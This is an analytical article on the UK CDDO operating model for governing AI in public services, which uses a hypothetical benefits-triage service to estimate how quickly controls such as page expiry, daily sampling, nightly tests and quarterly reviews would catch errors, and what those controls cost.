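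The level would depend partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published figures for its models, but it calculated them with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. A regulator would need access to the models to calculate perplexity independently.

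## One service worked through from launch to error

CDDO's operating model for AI in UK public services combines ownership, sign-off, re-certification and audit trails in one set of rules. The example below applies these rules to an invented benefits service with one outdated guidance page, to work out how soon each control would catch the error and what it would cost.

### Four tiers and one accountable owner

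CDDO released version 1.0 in May 2026. It sorts AI services into four risk tiers and sets stricter rules for each higher tier.

| Tier | Example | Accuracy floor | If the supplier changes the AI model | If staff change a source document |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1, low | Internal search | 70% | Tell the owner | Spot-check the quality |
| R2, medium | Drafting assistant | 85% | Rerun the tests and check for bias | Compare the rate of unsupported claims with the usual rate |
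| R3, high | Benefits triage | 92% | Pause the service and validate it again | Expert panel and a test of factual accuracy |
| R4, critical | Decisions with legal or safety consequences | 95% | Halt until the senior responsible owner signs off | Experts, an independent evaluation and a check of citations |

A service that falls below its accuracy floor must pause. At R3, accuracy must also not differ by more than five percentage points between protected groups, such as disabled and non-disabled people.

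Every service has a single senior responsible owner (SRO). In CDDO's role table, the SRO is accountable for the decision to go live and for re-certification. The service owner, who runs the service day to day, is accountable for monitoring and incidents. The two therefore need to agree before launch that the service owner can stop the system without waiting for the SRO.

CDDO sets rules for five kinds of update: a change to the prompt or configuration, retraining, a new version of the department's own model, a supplier's change of model, and a change to the documents the system searches. The ban on silent updates means every change of model must be recorded in a register and a decision log.

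The document's list of tiers requires quarterly re-certification only at R4, but its list of evidence for live services requires it at R3 and R4. A benefits triage service at R3 could therefore have four reviews a year or no fixed schedule.

### Official status

CDDO writes that every AI service in the UK public sector must meet its minimum commitments, but the document appears to have no official force. The web page that links to it, CDDO's *AI Technology Enablement*, is labelled "not an official GOV.UK page" and describes the content as work in progress.

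Official guidance exists elsewhere. The National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026), written for audit committees, refers public bodies to the government's AI Playbook. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), which the government published in September, uses the same nine categories of risk as the operating model. Under the toolkit, teams score each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, and set their own acceptable limits for performance. CDDO's *Purpose of the Toolkit*, a draft of that guidance, appeared on the same alpha site as the operating model, so the operating model may also become official.

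No department appears to have published an account of using the model, but some have their own arrangements. Under the Ministry of Justice's *AI governance framework*, for example, an internal design authority must approve every AI project before launch.

### A triage service and an outdated page

Suppose a department receives 6,000 benefit claims a day, seven days a week. An AI system reads each claim, searches the department's guidance and puts the claim in the urgent or the ordinary queue. The service goes live at R3 with 96% accuracy, so it puts 240 claims a day in the wrong queue. If accuracy fell to the 92% floor, it would put 480 a day in the wrong queue and still comply.

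On 6 April, the government changes a rule so that people who leave hospital with new care needs belong in the urgent queue. Nobody updates the guidance page, which still puts them in the ordinary queue. The system uses this page for 600 claims a day and now sorts 300 more of them wrongly. Its daily errors rise to 540 and its accuracy falls to 91%, just below the floor.

None of the five update rules would reliably apply. Nobody has changed the prompt, the department's model or the supplier's model. The rule on source documents comes closest, but it depends on the content team making a change, and the team hasn't made one. The retraining rule also covers "drift", a gradual change in the system's data or results, but somebody would first have to notice it.

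Monitoring for drift probably wouldn't help, because it compares recent claims and results with the usual pattern. Here the right answer has changed, but the same kinds of claims arrive and the system sorts them as before. *Beyond the Questionnaire* (2026), a concept paper that has not been peer-reviewed, describes a similar fault in which a system misroutes letters after a policy change. It proposes recording normal behaviour when a service goes live, so that staff can recognise later changes. That would work if the policy change brought in more letters of an unusual kind, but not if the letters stayed the same. The paper also finds that UK government checks on AI are strongest before launch, and it offers no evidence yet that its own proposals improve results.

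CDDO could close this gap by adding a sixth trigger for changes in the law or policy behind a source. The policy team would then have to tell the page's owner about a new rule before it took effect. CDDO would also need to add a row to its role table, which lists nobody as accountable for keeping guidance pages correct.

### How soon each control finds the error

An expiry date can prevent the error if the page's owner knows when the rule might change. Suppose the department sets all pages on this benefit to expire on 5 April, the day before the new rules begin. The system then can't use the old page, so it sends the 600 claims a day that depend on it to staff. Assuming a person takes five minutes to sort each claim, this adds 50 hours of work a day until the owner approves a new page. An expiry date in April wouldn't help if a court changed the rule in June.

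The system's 91% accuracy is below the 92% floor, but the check would miss this because CDDO measures accuracy on a stored test set whose answers still follow the old rule. On that set, the system would keep scoring about 96%.

A daily sample of real claims is more useful. Suppose reviewers check 60 random claims a day and catch half of the errors in them. Each sampled claim has a 5% chance of containing the new fault and a 2.5% chance of leading a reviewer to it, so the chance of finding at least one in a day is

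1 − 0.975⁶⁰ = 78%

The average wait is 1.3 days, during which the system sorts about 380 claims wrongly because of the outdated page. This assumes that reviewers check claims against the new rule, not the page.

The sample reveals the fault through one recognisable mistake rather than a fall in measured accuracy. With 60 claims, even perfect reviewers could measure accuracy only to within about seven percentage points. They would need about 4,700 claims, or 78 days of samples, for an 80% chance of showing that a service running at 91% was below 92%. Reviewers who catch only half of all errors would also overestimate accuracy, recording 98% before the rule change and 95.5% after it, so the service would appear well above its floor.

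Somebody therefore has to look up the cause of each error reviewers find. They find an average of 1.2 ordinary errors a day, and 2.7 errors a day once the page is out of date. If the extra errors all come from one page, two or three cases may be enough to identify that page.

With quarterly reviews alone, the department would take about 45 days on average to find the fault, assuming it does so at the first review. By then, the system would have sorted some 13,500 claims wrongly. If only R4 services need quarterly reviews, the department might not find the fault until a claimant complains. That could take weeks, because people in the ordinary queue may not know they belong in the urgent one.

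Correcting the page can cause further delay. At R3, a change to a source document requires an expert panel and a factual test. If these take a week and the old page stays in use, another 2,100 claims go to the wrong queue. The service owner should withdraw the page immediately and let the panel examine its replacement while staff sort the affected claims.

### Finding the affected claims

After stopping the error, the department still has to repair the misrouted claims. A forward search of the audit trail lists every claim for which the system used the outdated page, which is 600 a day. Half of those are in the wrong queue, but staff have to open all of them to find out which. Without the trail, they'd have to reopen all 6,000 claims from each day.

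| When the department finds the fault | Wrong claims | To reopen with a trail | To reopen without a trail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After 1.3 days (daily sample) | 380 | 770, or 64 hours | 7,700, or 640 hours |
| After 45 days (quarterly review) | 13,500 | 27,000, or 2,250 hours | 270,000, or 22,500 hours |

The hours again assume five minutes a claim. The worst case in the table would keep 11 people busy for a year.

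A real guidance error suggests five minutes may be far too low for complicated cases. Carer's Allowance is a UK benefit with a weekly earnings limit for people who spend at least 35 hours a week looking after someone. From April 2015 to September 2025, official guidance on averaging irregular earnings didn't match the law. *Unpaid carers impacted by unclear guidance to have debts cancelled*, a press release from the Department for Work and Pensions, says carers built up debts without realising they had broken the rules. No AI was involved, but staff working from one wrong source repeated its mistake for more than ten years.

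The department began reassessing these cases on 13 April 2026. It expects to review over 200,000 cases and to reduce, cancel or refund debts for around 25,000 carers, according to the UK Parliament's *Progress on responding to the recommendations from the Independent Review into overpayments* (2026). The government has provided £75 million over three financial years, which works out at up to £375 for each case reviewed and about £3,000 for each carer who benefits. The statement doesn't separate the cost of the reviews from any refunds. *DWP continues to persecute carers even as it begins overpayments review*, by Benefits and Work, an advice site critical of the department, says the work should take two years.

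The department may no longer have records for some older cases, because data protection law limits how long it can keep them. It plans to ask the carers affected to fill in an online form. Carers who don't hear about the form, or who have lost their payslips, may never get a correction.

Admitting the error didn't stop its effects either. The government accepted in November 2025 that the guidance had been wrong (minister's statement, Parallel Parliament, 2025). In a later letter published by UK Parliament, MPs complained that the department was still demanding repayments while it worked out how to reassess the cases.

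### Two different faults

The best control depends on the fault. Suppose the page is correct, but the supplier replaces the AI model and the new one sorts an extra 5% of claims wrongly. If the supplier gives notice, CDDO's rule for R3 is to pause the service and validate it again. This prevents the errors, but staff have to sort all 6,000 claims a day themselves. At five minutes each, that takes 500 hours, or 63 people working eight hours. If the supplier still offers the old version, the department can use it until the tests are finished and avoid most of this work.

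If the supplier gives no notice, a nightly run of 800 stored claims would probably reveal the change by morning. The test set that was useless for the outdated page works well here, because its stored answers are still right and about 40 of the system's answers would newly disagree with them. If the change comes at a random time of day, the system sorts about 150 claims wrongly on average before the test runs.

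Suppose an engineer accidentally lets the system close claims as duplicates, and it wrongly closes 20 a day. Its sorting stays 96% accurate, so neither the stored test nor the accuracy floor would detect the error. CDDO's update rules don't cover permissions, although a department could treat the new permission as a change of configuration. A hard limit that stops the triage system from closing any claim would prevent the harm.

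The table compares the average number of claims each fault would spoil before detection. It assumes that a quarterly review finds each fault the first time and that the daily sample includes closed claims.

| Control | Outdated page | Unannounced change of AI model | Permission to close claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Page expires before the rule changes | 0 | No effect | No effect |
| Hard limit on permissions | No effect | No effect | 0 |
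| Nightly test on stored claims | No effect | 150 | No effect |
| Daily sample of 60 claims | 380 | 380 | 210 |
| Quarterly review | 13,500 | 13,500 | 900 |

The daily sample works against all three faults, though it is never the best control. It takes about ten days on average to find the wrongly closed claims because there are so few of them. For a department that can't predict its next fault, a general check like this is a sensible addition to the faster, more specialised ones.

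### The price in hours and delay

There are few published figures on the time and staff these controls require. The best available come from Australia, where 21 government agencies tried out a draft AI impact assessment in late 2024. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Context, data and rationale* reports that completing the form took one to five working days in 70% of survey responses, and that the whole process took 11 to 20 working days in 22%. Just over half of the assessments involved one to four people. The uses assessed were mostly low-risk, and the survey measured elapsed time, not hours of work.

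The estimates for the triage service therefore rest on assumptions.

| Control | Assumption | Hours a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Page owners and expiry | 400 pages, ten minutes each, twice a year | 130 |
| Daily sample | 60 claims, five minutes each | 1,830 |
| Looking up causes | 1.2 errors a day, ten minutes each | 70 |
| Nightly test | Two hours a week to keep the stored answers correct | 100 |
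| Quarterly review | Four people for five full days each time | 640 |
| Practice searches of the audit trail | One person for one day a month | 100 |

The total is about 2,870 hours, or the work of roughly one and a half people. That is less than five seconds for each of the year's 2.2 million claims. The total leaves out software, storage and the work of building the audit trail.

The sample takes up most of the time spent on the controls, at 1,900 hours a year including looking up causes. Finding one outdated page after 1.3 days instead of 45 saves nearly 2,200 hours of reopening claims. If one such fault occurs each year, the sample saves more time than it takes, even before counting the harm to people who wait in the wrong queue. If a fault like this occurs only once in five years, the department would have to justify the sample by the harm it prevents.

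Delay before launch can be a far greater burden than the controls themselves. In the Australian trial, higher-risk uses needed an extended assessment that included a legal review. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Findings and recommendations*, agencies' legal teams usually need at least several weeks to give advice. Agencies finished none of the 14 extended assessments during the three-month trial, partly because they gave priority to other work.

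If legal advice delays the triage service by four weeks, staff have to sort 168,000 claims by hand in the meantime. That takes 14,000 hours, nearly five times the staff time the controls take in a year. The department can avoid some of this delay by asking for the advice while engineers are still building the service. Skipping the advice would not be worth the time saved, since Robodebt ran for years on a calculation that broke the law.

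### Whether clear rules speed adoption

CDDO argues that written rules would help departments move faster. It says the most common failure is that departments don't deploy AI at all, because nobody knows what is good enough, but it gives no figures. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* similarly claims, also without figures, that unclear limits on acceptable risk will "eventually stifle innovation".

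The Australian agencies gave some support to this idea. They reported low confidence in adopting AI without mandatory rules for individual uses, and seemed reluctant to invest in complex projects without clear criteria for showing that the projects were safe. But they also blamed limited resources, and the trial didn't measure whether any agency launched a service sooner. It also didn't test reassessment after a major change, because no system changed enough during the trial to need it.

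British evidence also points to other obstacles. In a National Audit Office survey of government bodies, 70% named a skills shortage as a barrier, according to UKAuthority's *Government needs a plan to achieve potential with AI*. The National Audit Office's *Government encouraged to tackle barriers to realising the benefits of AI* adds old IT systems and poor data to the list. The survey predates the current generation of AI models, but clearer rules would still not replace old IT systems.

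Departments have also adopted AI without waiting for common rules. Compare the Cloud's *Every UK Government Department Now Uses AI* reports on a survey of 30 departments in which the share using AI rose from 81% to 100% in a year, though 37% still had no formal AI strategy. A public relations firm appears to have commissioned the survey, and "using AI" may mean only that some staff have a drafting assistant.

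The claim is most plausible for low-risk tools. CDDO lists approved uses at R1 and R2 that a team can launch without a separate board review. A triage service at R3 still needs approval from a departmental board. Clear rules might save its team weeks of argument about which tests to run, but they could also add tests the team would otherwise have skipped.

Departments could settle the question by recording when each service starts its pilot and when it goes live, then comparing early adopters of the rules with later ones. They would also need to count wrong decisions made after launch, because a department could launch a month sooner by missing a fault that takes two years to repair.
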